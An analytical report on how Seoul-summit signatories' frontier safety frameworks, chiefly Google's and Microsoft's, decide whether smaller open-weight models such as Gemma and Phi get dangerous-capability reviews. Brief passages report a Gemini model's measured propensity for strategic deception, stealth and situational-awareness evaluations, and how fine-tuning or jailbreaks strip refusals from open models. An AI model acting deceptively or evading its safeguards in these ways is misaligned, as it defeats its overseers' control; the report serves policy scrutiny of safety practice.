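# How the Seoul signatories' safety frameworks treat their smaller open-weight models

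## What did companies promise at Seoul, and which models does the promise cover?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary pledges about the risks of the most capable AI models. Sixteen companies made them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted. In its press release, the UK government presented the pledges as building on the agreements from the first such summit, held at Bletchley in Britain the previous November. It highlighted the promise that, in the extreme, a company will not develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot sufficiently reduce.

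Five of the signatories to these pledges (Google, Microsoft, IBM, NVIDIA and Cohere) publish models that anyone can download, and most of those models are smaller and weaker than the best systems. The pledges apply only to "frontier" models, and each company has had to define that word for itself.

### Who signed

AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists the first sixteen signatories. Nine were American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI). Cohere was Canadian, Mistral AI was French, Samsung Electronics and Naver were South Korean, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute were from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai was Chinese.

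NVIDIA publicly became a signatory on 7 February 2025, almost nine months after Google, Microsoft, IBM and Cohere signed and three days before the follow-up summit in Paris. That day, officials added organisations to the list in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the only change they logged after publishing the page. They didn't name the new signatories in the log, but MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them the same day as NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. NVIDIA may have agreed to the commitments somewhat earlier.

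### What they agreed to do

The text has eight numbered commitments, and the first four contain most of the substance. A signatory assesses a frontier model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training, considering foreseeable misuse as well as ordinary use. It sets thresholds, which are levels of severe risk it would consider intolerable without adequate countermeasures, and gives examples of situations that would cross them. It describes those countermeasures, which range from changing how the model behaves to protecting unreleased weights. It also sets out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may then continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no countermeasure can achieve that, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

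In the other four commitments, signatories promise to keep improving their methods, to assign staff and money to the work, to report publicly on how they carry it out, and to explain what role outsiders play in the assessments. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, though they should still share these with trusted parties such as their home governments. The text does not name anyone to enforce the commitments.

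Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework before the summit in France. In this document, a company sets out which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds, and what it does when a model reaches one. An assessment against those thresholds is called a threshold review. Twelve companies had published a framework by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR looked for nine elements in each framework, including capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, and a schedule of evaluations.

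In that comparison, METR found all nine elements in the frameworks of Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Microsoft. It found three in Cohere's and three in NVIDIA's, and neither of these had capability thresholds or conditions for halting deployment. A later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also credits NVIDIA with accountability measures. IBM is not among the twelve companies compared. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published policies, records that IBM summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks.

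In these counts, METR recorded whether an element was present, not how good it was. A company without a *capability* threshold has not necessarily broken its promise, because the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by estimates of risk, by safeguards or by the setting in which a model operates. NVIDIA, for example, sorts risk by a model's capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy. Still, it is hard to see how a company could keep the promise to hold a model back without writing down when it would do so.

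Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found their commitments too vague for a reader to predict a company's decisions or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted the best practice from each of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

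### What counts as frontier

Near the end of the Seoul text, the signatories define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". They then limit the pledges to frontier AI, stating that references to AI models or systems "pertain to frontier AI models or systems only".

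Everything above therefore hangs on a prior question. A company first decides whether a model is frontier, and only if the answer is yes does it owe an assessment, a comparison with its thresholds, or a decision to hold the model back. A rule that settles this prior question is a scope test. For a model that fails the scope test, the company has promised nothing at Seoul, even if the model turns out to be dangerous. (It may of course test the model anyway, under its own policies or for its own reasons.)

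The definition leaves a good deal to the company applying it, including the date of comparison. The most advanced models of May 2024 set a far lower bar than those of late 2026. The natural reading is that a company compares a new model with the best models available when it is released. On that reading, a small model released now could equal everything that existed when the companies signed and still fall outside the pledges. Risk thresholds do not usually move in this way. If a model can give a novice serious help towards a biological weapon, that help is no less dangerous because a rival has since released a more capable model.

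The phrase "the most advanced models" is also ambiguous. It most plainly means the most advanced anywhere, but a company writing rules for its own staff may well take it to mean the most advanced models it makes itself.

The definition also includes no benchmark, and it is unclear whether a model must match the leaders in every capability or only in some. Small models are often uneven. One might come close to the leaders at writing code while trailing them badly in biology, and if the danger under review is hacking, the coding result is the one that matters. It is also unclear whether "general-purpose" covers specialised descendants of general models. And because the definition covers systems as well as models, a company has to decide whether to compare its rivals with the bare model or with the same model connected to software tools.

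Finally, each company decides for itself whether a model counts as frontier. The signatories wrote that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, but they wrote nothing similar about whether a model is in scope. The general promise of transparency might oblige a company to explain why it classed a model as outside the frontier, but the text does not directly require this.

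### Three readings

Companies have filled these gaps in three ways, and the choice matters a great deal for open models.

Some companies compare a new model with the best from any developer, typically on public benchmarks, and start a threshold review if it comes close enough. This approach is the closest to the Seoul wording. But a company that stayed a year behind the leaders might never review any of its models, however capable they became, because the leaders would keep improving too.

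Other companies compare new models with their own best one. They review a new flagship but not models that fall clearly below it, reasoning that if the flagship is short of a dangerous level, the weaker models must be too. That seems right until the flagship reaches a threshold and the company relies on safeguards around it that a downloadable model cannot carry. The rule also affects companies very differently. Google's Gemma models would escape review because they sit below its Gemini models. IBM has no stronger family than Granite, so the rule would require it to review the best Granite model, however far that model trailed the field.

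The remaining approach uses a criterion that is easier to check than capability. A company can classify a model as frontier if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, exceeds a fixed threshold. Or it can adopt a legal category, such as models with systemic risk under European Union rules, which presume such risk above 10^25 FLOP. A company knows a model's compute before training ends, and outsiders can at least estimate it. But compute tracks capability only loosely. In distillation, for instance, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the small model acquires some of the stronger one's skill with a fraction of the compute.

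### Why downloadable models are a special case

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Most leading developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, so they can monitor use, block a customer, add a filter or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, gives up these controls because anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that downloads of Google's Gemma models had passed one billion. That figure must include many repeat downloads, but those copies would remain even if Google deleted every Gemma file from its own pages.

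Safeguards are no more durable. Filters on a company's servers do not protect a copy on someone else's computer. The model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests does come with the weights, but a user can weaken or erase it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning is also a large part of why people want open models, because it lets a hospital, for example, adapt a model to its records. Mint's *Google introduces MedGemma 2* (2026) reports more than 1,000 specialised derivatives of MedGemma, Google's medical branch of Gemma.

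So for an open model, the assessment before release is the developer's last chance to act on the findings. The Seoul commitments contain no rule for this case. They mention weights twice, both times about securing weights that a company has not released.

Some developers publish research weights, which anyone can download under a licence that forbids commercial use. This keeps law-abiding businesses from building products on the model without paying. It does little to prevent misuse, since a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a cyberattack.

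### The five model families

Here, a "smaller" model is one that trails the leading models of its developer or of the field. There is no fixed size cutoff, and the five families differ a great deal in size. According to Mint, the 26-billion-parameter version of MedGemma 2 needs about 58 gigabytes of memory to run at 16-bit precision, which is within reach of a good workstation. The version for small devices needs 18 gigabytes. Some larger models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token (a word or piece of a word). The parameters used for each token are called active parameters, and their number is a better guide than the total to the computing power needed to run the model.

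The table gives one representative model from each family.

| Family | Developer | Model | Parameters | Licence | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Google | Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | Apache 2.0 | June 2026 |
| Phi | Microsoft | Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | MIT | February 2025 |
| Granite | IBM | Granite 4.2 | 3, 8 and 30 billion | Apache 2.0 | August 2026 |
| Nemotron | NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion (12 billion active) | NVIDIA's own open licence | March 2026 |
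| Command and Aya | Cohere | Command A | 111 billion | Non-commercial (research weights) | March 2025 |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive licences. The French article *IBM lance Granite 4.2* explains that companies may download, modify and deploy the Granite models without paying royalties.

Google DeepMind describes its *Gemma* family as lightweight open models that share the technology behind Gemini. In *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, Lacombe and Martins (2026) presented the model as one for laptops. MedGemma 2, which Google made generally available on 4 December 2026, still uses the Gemma 4 architecture.

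Microsoft named its newest small open model Aion Instruct rather than Phi. *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the model has 2.3 billion parameters and an MIT licence, and that it replaced Phi-4-mini in Microsoft's Edge browser. Cohere has also published more model weights since Command A.

NVIDIA has moved fastest. In November 2026 it was promoting scientific uses of a newer open model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and in December it announced Nemotron 3.5 Decision, which makes quick choices on behalf of software agents. The first model of the next generation, Nemotron 4 Super, is due in early 2027. Nemotron 3 Ultra is from the same generation as the model in the table, but it is several times larger than Nemotron 3 Super and is not small by parameter count.

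## Does Google review Gemma models against its danger thresholds?

Google has not committed to reviewing Gemma models against its danger thresholds, and it has published no results from such a review of Gemma 4. Its rules require a review only for models it considers frontier, which it identifies by comparing them with its other models. Google decides whether to review weaker models. It may well have tested Gemma 4 for dangerous capabilities anyway, but outsiders cannot confirm that from what it has released.

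### The thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page still listed that version as the newest in late July. In September, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported changes that match version 3.1.

Google builds the framework around critical capability levels. To set each one, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. Three of the levels concern misuse. A model reaches the first if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons to add to the expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The second is similar but covers high-impact cyber attacks. The third, which Google calls exploratory,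 covers manipulating people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Two further levels concern AI research. A model reaches one if it substantially speeds up AI progress, and the other if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

In version 3.1 Google added a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. The two levels so far cover CBRN weapons and models with enough situational awareness and stealth that Google could not rule out their significantly undermining human control.

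Google mainly uses what it calls early warning evaluations, which test for specific dangerous skills, to judge how close a model is to the critical levels. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below those levels so that it has warning before a model reaches them. Staff try to give the model the software tools, computing time and other help that a real user might give it, because Google recognises that outsiders may work harder than its own testers to draw out a capability. This is especially important for a downloadable model, which outsiders can work on for as long as they like.

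### Which models Google has to review

Google promises to review a new frontier model against its danger thresholds before first deploying it outside the company, and calls this review a critical capability assessment. It may skip the review for small private releases to trusted testers, but that exception can't cover a model anyone can download.

For later versions of the same model, Google starts with a lighter check called a material capability change assessment. After a round of post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant), staff look at the new version's origins, size, input types and general benchmark scores. They repeat the full assessment only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or clearly better performance, and they also believe the gain could undermine their reasons for judging the model's risks acceptable. They may run reduced early warning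 evaluations to decide whether it could.

Whether any of this applies to Gemma depends on how Google defines a frontier model. The glossary definition lists general properties such as training on a large data set, the ability to do a wide range of tasks, and "high-impact capabilities". It adds that a frontier model's "agentic and reasoning-based general capabilities near or exceed those of other Google models". A Gemma model would therefore have to come close to Gemini to qualify.

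Google does not define "near" or specify which "other Google models" it means. It presumably means its strongest models, since nearly every release would qualify if the phrase were read literally to include its other small models. The comparison is also based on general ability, so a model with one dangerous skill could still not qualify.

The glossary entry defines "Frontier AI Models or Models" together, so the plain word "model" elsewhere in the framework also means a frontier model. Google's promise to assess "a model" at various stages of development therefore applies to frontier models. Google adds that its approaches are not exclusive to models it thinks could pose a severe risk, and that it has other safety practices, but it specifies no particular test there.

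The one explicit exception is that Google says it "may also apply material capability change assessments to models not on the frontier" to find out whether a critical capability assessment is required. The word "required" suggests that Google would regard a full review as due if a weaker model turned out to be capable enough. A Gemma model could therefore get a threshold review, but the initial assessment is optional, and Google names no event that would oblige it to do one.

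Google has also not explained whether it would compare a Gemma model with an earlier Gemma model or with a Gemini model it had already assessed. It compares a new version of a flagship model with the last checkpoint that went through a full assessment, but Gemma 4 may have no such predecessor in the Gemma line. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) gives a competitive programming rating of 2150 for the largest Gemma 4 model and 110 for the largest Gemma 3 model. That is plainly a material increase over Gemma 3, but it might be no increase over an already assessed Gemini model.

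Google's marketing does not help to settle the question. Google DeepMind sells the larger Gemma 4 models under the phrase "Frontier intelligence", and it promises "frontier-level performance at each size" on the model card, the information sheet that accompanies the weights. The words "at each size" probably limit the claim to comparisons with models of similar size. A model can outperform all others of 31 billion parameters and still perform far worse than Gemini. Google does not state in the card or the technical report whether it classed Gemma 4 as a frontier model under the framework.

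Google's framework also does not identify who makes the initial internal judgment about whether the rest of its process applies to a Gemma model. Its one-paragraph description of governance refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall but called the governance description thin, and objected that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

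### What earlier versions required

Google published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, four days before the companies made their pledges at Seoul. In it, Google described testing "frontier models" periodically but did not define the term. It aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute is a single measure of a model's performance that combines its size, its data, the computation spent on it and improvements in algorithms. Google roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponded to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large.

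That schedule suits a line of ever-larger flagships, because staff test again once the newest model has moved far enough beyond the last one they tested. Gemma models were smaller than existing Gemini models, so they would presumably not have set off a new round, although Google never spelled this out. Version 1.0 did suit open models in one respect, because Google counted as part of a model's capabilities whatever the model could gain from "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and added software. In the matching passage of version 3.1, Google mentions software scaffolding, computing power and "other augmentations" but not fine-tuning.

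Version 2.0 of the framework followed on 4 February 2025. According to the summary in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, Google again required evaluations of how close models were to critical levels and added strategies for detecting models that deceive their developers about their aims.

By version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), dated 22 September 2025, the rule had nearly its present form. Google would assess risk before the first external deployment of a new frontier model and again when a later version had materially better capabilities. The framework had no glossary, and its descriptions of its scope and the assessment steps did not define a frontier model or mention non-frontier models. The duty to reassess later versions ended when Google retired the model or deployed a more capable one, although Google cannot retire downloaded copies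 of Gemma.

In version 3.1, Google stated a limit that versions 1.0 and 3.0 had left readers to infer, so it was not withdrawing an earlier promise to review Gemma. It also mentioned, for the first time in the passages on assessment, the option of reviewing models below that limit. On paper this is a small gain for oversight of open models, because Google acknowledges that a model below the frontier could need a full review.

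Google released the first Gemma 4 weights on 2 April 2026, according to Kili Technology, a company that supplies training data. Version 3.0 of Google's safety framework applied to that release, because version 3.1 came out fifteen days later. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 came out in June, under version 3.1. Google treats two models as versions of one another only if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. The Gemma Team trained the June model from scratch on a new design, so it counted as a new model, and the framework required a full assessment if it was a frontier model. It almost certainly was not, because it trails the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on most benchmarks, which left only the optional check.

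### If a Gemma model did reach a threshold

If Google did review a Gemma model and found that it had reached one of the misuse levels, it would release the model only if safeguards brought the remaining risk down to an acceptable level and the weights were adequately secured. For the three misuse levels, Google recommends what it calls Security Level 2+, which is the second level on a scale devised by RAND, an American research institute, plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

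Google gives up security in this sense altogether when it publishes weights, so its framework also lets them pass if Google judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Version 3.0 had the same clause. Google does not describe how it would weigh the benefits against the risks, or commit to publishing the result. As worded, the clause would let Google release the weights of a model that had reached a critical capability level, provided it also met the first condition.

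That first condition looks harder for an open model to meet. Google lists safety training, monitoring, action against abusive accounts, detection and patching of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its refusals), user verification, and rewards for reporting flaws. Only the safety training stays with a model after someone downloads it. For a model at a critical level, Google also wants a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable. It is hard to see how that argument could rest mostly on safety training, which people who download the model can reverse.

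Google also lets its reviewers consider what other public models can do. It reasons that its own release is less likely to add much risk if another company's public model has reached the same level and has weaker safeguards. This will often favour Gemma, because if a Gemma model reached a threshold, another open model would quite possibly have reached it already. Several larger open models from Chinese developers, including GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6, rank above the largest Gemma 4 in a table of human ratings that the Gemma Team published.

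These provisions apply only to models that Google assesses. Google deems a model acceptable if the assessment shows that it has reached no threshold, but it does not say whether a model it has not assessed is acceptable.

### What Google has published about Gemma

Google disclosed more about dangerous capabilities for earlier generations of Gemma. When it released the first Gemma models in February 2024, it listed CBRN risks among the things it had tested for but gave no scores. Its Gemma 2 report that summer gave results on hacking challenges, persuasion, knowledge relevant to CBRN weapons, and self-proliferation, meaning a model's ability to obtain resources and run copies of itself.

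Google's researchers narrowed the testing for Gemma 3 in March 2025. They argued in the technical report that thoroughly evaluating a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones, so they would keep in-depth tests for cases where a model might carry a heightened risk. They made one such exception for Gemma 3, testing its knowledge of harmful substances because it had improved at science and mathematics. They used multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear risks and a separate set of questions on chemical hazards, and concluded that its knowledge in these areas was low.

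A low score on such a test suggests that a model is less likely to be useful to an attacker. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes multiple-choice questions as high-level signals, covering information that someone would need to cause harm but that would not be enough by itself. The test does not show whether the model could help someone who supplied documents containing the missing information, or how much it would learn from further training on them.

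Other open-weight developers did not document their safeguards much better. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) compared ten models released in 2025 by the developers with the most downloads. Six came with some description of how the developer filtered the training data. The description for Gemma 3 was one to three sentences long, while the one for IBM's Granite 3.3 had its own section. Hardly any of the developers reported whether they had tested their safeguards against deliberate tampering.

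Google made a much stronger claim about Gemma 4, stating on the model card that it "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as our proprietary Gemini models". The Gemma Team repeats this almost word for word in the technical report, and it also appears on the product page. Taken literally, it would mean that Gemma 4 had been through the early warning evaluations, since Google runs those on Gemini.

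The details that follow describe something narrower. According to Google DeepMind, the evaluations align with its safety policies, which aim to prevent harmful content of five kinds:

- child sexual abuse material and exploitation
- dangerous content, such as promoting suicide or giving instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm
- sexually explicit content
- hate speech
- harassment

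Google's staff ran automated and human tests on Gemma 4 with the safety filters switched off. They report "minimal policy violations" at every model size, for both text and image prompts, as well as major improvements over earlier Gemma models and few unjustified refusals. They do not give violation rates or the number of prompts, so a reader cannot tell what "minimal" means. They also do not compare the results with Gemini's, although the tests are supposed to be the same.

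Neither the card nor the technical report includes any result for CBRN weapons, hacking, or any critical or tracked capability level. The card doesn't mention the framework, and the report mentions it only once, where the Gemma Team writes that it aims to "balance development speed with targeted safety testing" while upholding the framework's commitments. The report doesn't specify what the testing targeted. It cites Google's 2024 announcement of the framework, although Google had published versions 3.0 and 3.1 by the time the report came out in July 2026.

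The "dangerous content" category overlaps with the framework because it would include instructions for making a weapon. But a content test records whether the model complies with forbidden requests, while in an early warning evaluation, evaluators try to find out how much the model could help a determined person. A model that knows a great deal about pathogens but reliably refuses to discuss them would do well on the content test and might still alarm Google in the early warning evaluation. The early warning result matters more for an open model because users can train the refusals away.

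Google publishes Gemma 4 in two forms, an instruction-tuned one that behaves as an assistant and a pre-trained one without that tuning. The Gemma Team describes aligning its "fine-tuned models" with the safety policies, so the pre-trained models have presumably had little or none of this training. Google did filter their training data to remove child abuse material and some personal information, and to reduce unsafe output more generally, but it does not mention removing material on weapons or hacking.

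### What Gemini 3 Pro got

The Gemini 3 Pro report, published in November 2025, five months before Google released Gemma 4, shows what Google publishes when it applies the framework in full. The report covers only severe risks. For each domain, it gives the methods, the results and a decision on each threshold.

| Domain | How Google tested Gemini 3 Pro | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Multiple-choice and open-ended questions; experts trying to extract help with attack scenarios | Neither the alert threshold nor the critical level reached |
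| Cyber attacks | 12 hard challenges on single skills; 13 newer challenges simulating whole attacks | 11 of 12 and 0 of 13 solved; alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | Study of 610 people's beliefs and behaviour | Neither reached |
| AI research | Machine-learning tasks from the benchmark RE-Bench | Substantially below the alert threshold |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | 11 challenges on situational awareness; 4 on stealth | 3 of 11 and 1 of 4 solved; critical level not reached |

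Google put considerable effort into bringing out the model's abilities in these tests. In the cyber tests, it let the model use a command line, run scripts and search the web, made 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Outside groups tested the model separately, using their own methods. One sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy. Another found that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google published that finding and explained why it thought severe harm was very unlikely to result.

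The report also gives an example of the lighter check. Google ran its full CBRN evaluations on a slightly earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. Staff then compared the final version's general capabilities with the earlier version's, found no material change, and ran limited extra tests as a precaution before deciding not to repeat the whole suite. Google could do much the same for a Gemma model by comparing it with an assessed Gemini model, running a few cut-down evaluations and publishing the conclusion in a paragraph, which would take far less work than the full review.

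Google still writes separate safety accounts for its flagship models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post it published on 13 October 2026, describes its approach to safety and security for its newest frontier model.

### Untested or unpublished?

This evidence doesn't show whether Google tested Gemma 4 for dangerous capabilities. It is consistent with at least three explanations. Google may have run the early warning evaluations and not published the results. It may have carried out the optional check, concluded that Gemma 4 needed no full review, and not reported this. Or it may have relied on what it knew about Gemini and tested Gemma 4 only for harmful content.

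Google's claim of "the same rigorous safety evaluations" favours the first account, if Google meant it literally, and the sentence about upholding the framework favours it more weakly. Google's silence is poor evidence of neglect, because the framework does not commit it to publishing assessment results. Google aims to inform the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and otherwise decides for itself what to disclose. It could therefore have tested Gemma 4 thoroughly and published nothing without breaking its own rules.

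On the other hand, Google had published a capability result for Gemma 3, including the type of question it used, and could easily have added a similar line to the Gemma 4 card. It would have had good reason to publish a reassuring result. It had also already explained, for Gemma 3, why it thought a weaker model usually needs less testing. The most likely explanation seems to be that Google relied mainly on its results for Gemini, perhaps with a few targeted tests that it did not describe. This is an inference from what Google has and has not published, and a statement from Google could show it to be wrong.

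If Google relied on Gemini, its reasoning was reasonable for a model released in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the critical levels a few months earlier, so if Gemma 4 was weaker in every relevant skill, it could not have reached them either. Google has not published a comparison in each domain to show that Gemma 4 was weaker, though it is a fair guess that a model of 31 billion parameters trails Google's flagship on hacking or weapons knowledge.

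Gemini's results leave two gaps, however. First, Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks, so Google continued to apply safeguards to it as a precaution. Google cannot apply all of those safeguards to Gemma, so a result it found acceptable for Gemini may not be acceptable for an open model near the same threshold. Second, Google tested Gemini 3 Pro before creating the tracked levels. The tracked level for stealth closely matches an exploratory level that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach. The tracked level for CBRN weapons has no such counterpart in the 2025 report, so staff could not use that report to tell whether a model falls below this lower level.

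Google's experience with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, suggests that these verdicts are not always clear-cut. Google at first could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level for CBRN weapons, and it concluded that the model had not after further analysis. If staff can be unsure about a flagship after running the full suite of tests on it, they have less reason to be sure about a smaller model based on the flagship's results, particularly when a mistaken release cannot be reversed.

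Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-wide review that would cover more models than the company's own review does. According to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, he wants laboratories to submit models for outside review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, with tests for cyber, biological and agentic risks. The review would cover both open and closed models. It would exempt non-frontier models built by startups or academic institutions, but that wording would not exempt a non-frontier model built by Google.

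## When does Microsoft's framework apply to a Phi model?

Microsoft's safety framework applies to a Phi model if a frontier AI law covers the model, or if Microsoft made it by fine-tuning another model very heavily. The Phi models released so far are probably too small to meet the first condition. Until February 2026, Microsoft decided whether the framework applied by comparing a model with the best in the field. Google still relies on a comparison between Gemma and its other models.

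### The scope test of 2025

Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, and traces it to the Seoul commitments. Microsoft promised to assess its "most advanced AI models." To identify them, staff had to screen any model if its developers were optimizing it for frontier capabilities, if Microsoft otherwise expected that it might have such capabilities, or if its pre-training used more than 10^26 FLOP. Microsoft acknowledged that compute predicts performance imperfectly. It planned to revisit the threshold as training became more efficient and as developers found other ways to improve models, such as letting them compute for longer before answering.

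In a footnote, Microsoft defined frontier capabilities as either a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of six general skills or performance beyond the frontier in most of them (at least four). This is a higher bar than the Seoul definition, which also counts models that match the most advanced ones. Read strictly, Microsoft's definition would have excluded a model that matched the best in all six skills. The second test lowered the bar slightly, since staff only had to expect that a model *might* have frontier capabilities.

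A team building a small, fast Phi model is not optimizing for frontier capabilities, and no model of that size is trained with anywhere near 10^26 FLOP. But under the second test, Microsoft would still have had to screen a Phi model of any size if it had looked likely to leap ahead of the field in, for example, mathematical reasoning.

### What changed in 2026

Microsoft dropped all three tests from the current version of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2026. It now screens any model that a frontier AI law covers, and its examples of such laws are New York's RAISE Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act. In the change log, Microsoft describes this as aligning the framework's scope with that of regulations. It also deleted the definition of frontier capabilities, although it still uses the term to decide which models get a closer look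 after the screen.

The new rule may well cover more large models, because the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of Microsoft's old one. On paper it covers fewer small models, because the laws classify models largely by training compute and Microsoft's expectations about a model no longer count. The framework would not obviously apply to a small model that turned out to be surprisingly capable.

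Microsoft plays down the change, writing in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) that the year's revisions to the framework "do not reflect shifts in operational policy" and mainly give outsiders a clearer view of its practice. That could be true if staff were already choosing models by legal category, or if the new wording did not change how any actual model was treated. Staff may also still screen a small model that surprises them, but Microsoft no longer commits to doing so.

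Outsiders can check the legal test more easily than they can check what a team expected of its own model. But the scope of a voluntary commitment now depends mostly on statutes. If a legislature raised its threshold or repealed its law, Microsoft's obligation to screen could shrink too.

### The first screen

Microsoft calls the screen a leading indicator assessment. Staff run the model through benchmarks in six areas:

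- software engineering at an advanced level
- planning, using tools and acting independently
- reasoning about science and mathematics
- reasoning over long documents
- reasoning in general
- spatial awareness

None of these is dangerous in itself, but Microsoft regards them as precursors of the dangerous capabilities it tracks. It says that general benchmarks are currently its most useful early sign, and it intends to test the dangerous capabilities more directly as evaluation methods mature. Since 2026 it has also described using risk models to rule out some scenarios at this stage. These models set out how an attack might unfold and which technical steps would hold an attacker back.

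Microsoft includes a benchmark only if the best models typically score below 70% on it, it measures an advanced general skill and not a specific application such as market prediction, and it has enough questions to average out the randomness in a model's answers. The 70% rule excludes tests that are too easy to distinguish between leading models. It also means that Microsoft has to replace the benchmarks with harder ones as models improve, so the bar moves over time, much as it does under the Seoul definition.

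Microsoft staff screen a model during pre-training, after pre-training, after post-training and before deployment. Microsoft added the post-training check in 2026, which makes sense now that so much of a model's capability comes from that stage. For models in scope, staff repeat the screen at least every six months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

### The deeper assessment

A model that demonstrates "frontier capabilities" in the screen goes on to a deeper capability assessment. Microsoft no longer defines "frontier capabilities", so a reader can't tell how well a model must score to go further.

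In this second stage, staff test directly for dangerous capabilities and deliberately try to bring them out. They may fine-tune the model on the relevant skill, connect it to tools or have several copies work together, using resources comparable to those of the attackers they have in mind. They also consider how much the model adds to what is already available, including other open-weight models, and then rate it on each tracked capability. Microsoft tracked three capabilities in 2025, and its thresholds for them did not change in 2026.

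| Rating | CBRN weapons | Cyber attacks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Refuses, or gives only public information | Gathers public information; can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Completes a few basic tasks, such as coding jobs of under an hour |
| Medium | Gives an expert some help with a known threat | Partly automates simple steps for a low-skilled attacker | Handles tasks of a few hours but needs help with complex errors |
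| High | Meaningfully helps an expert with a novel threat, or someone with a general science education with a known one | Meaningfully helps a low-to-medium skilled attacker cause severe disruption | Handles general tasks worth several days of work, or nearly all coding at expert level |
| Critical | Helps an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person | Helps a low-skilled attacker exploit major vulnerabilities, or an expert group beat hardened targets | Fully automates AI research at a fraction of the labour cost |

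In 2026 Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the tracked capabilities, but it has not yet set levels for either.

Microsoft can deploy a model rated low or medium under its ordinary rules. If a model is rated high or critical, staff must add safeguards and test it again until the rating falls to medium or below. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Executives make the final decision based on a written case that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

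These rules would suit an open model poorly, because Microsoft gives a low CBRN rating to a model that refuses weapons questions, and anyone who downloads the model can train it to stop refusing. Microsoft's testers might well notice this, since fine-tuning is one of their methods for bringing out capabilities, but the threshold's wording doesn't require them to discount a refusal.

The security rules are stricter. Microsoft bases a model's security on its rating *before* safeguards, and its examples of measures for a high rating include encrypting the weights and restricting access to them. Safety training that lowered the rating to medium would not obviously lift those requirements. Microsoft says it tailors security to how it releases a model, which leaves some latitude, but it has no equivalent of Google's clause allowing an open release when the benefits outweigh the risks. A Phi model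 with a high rating would be hard to publish under these rules.

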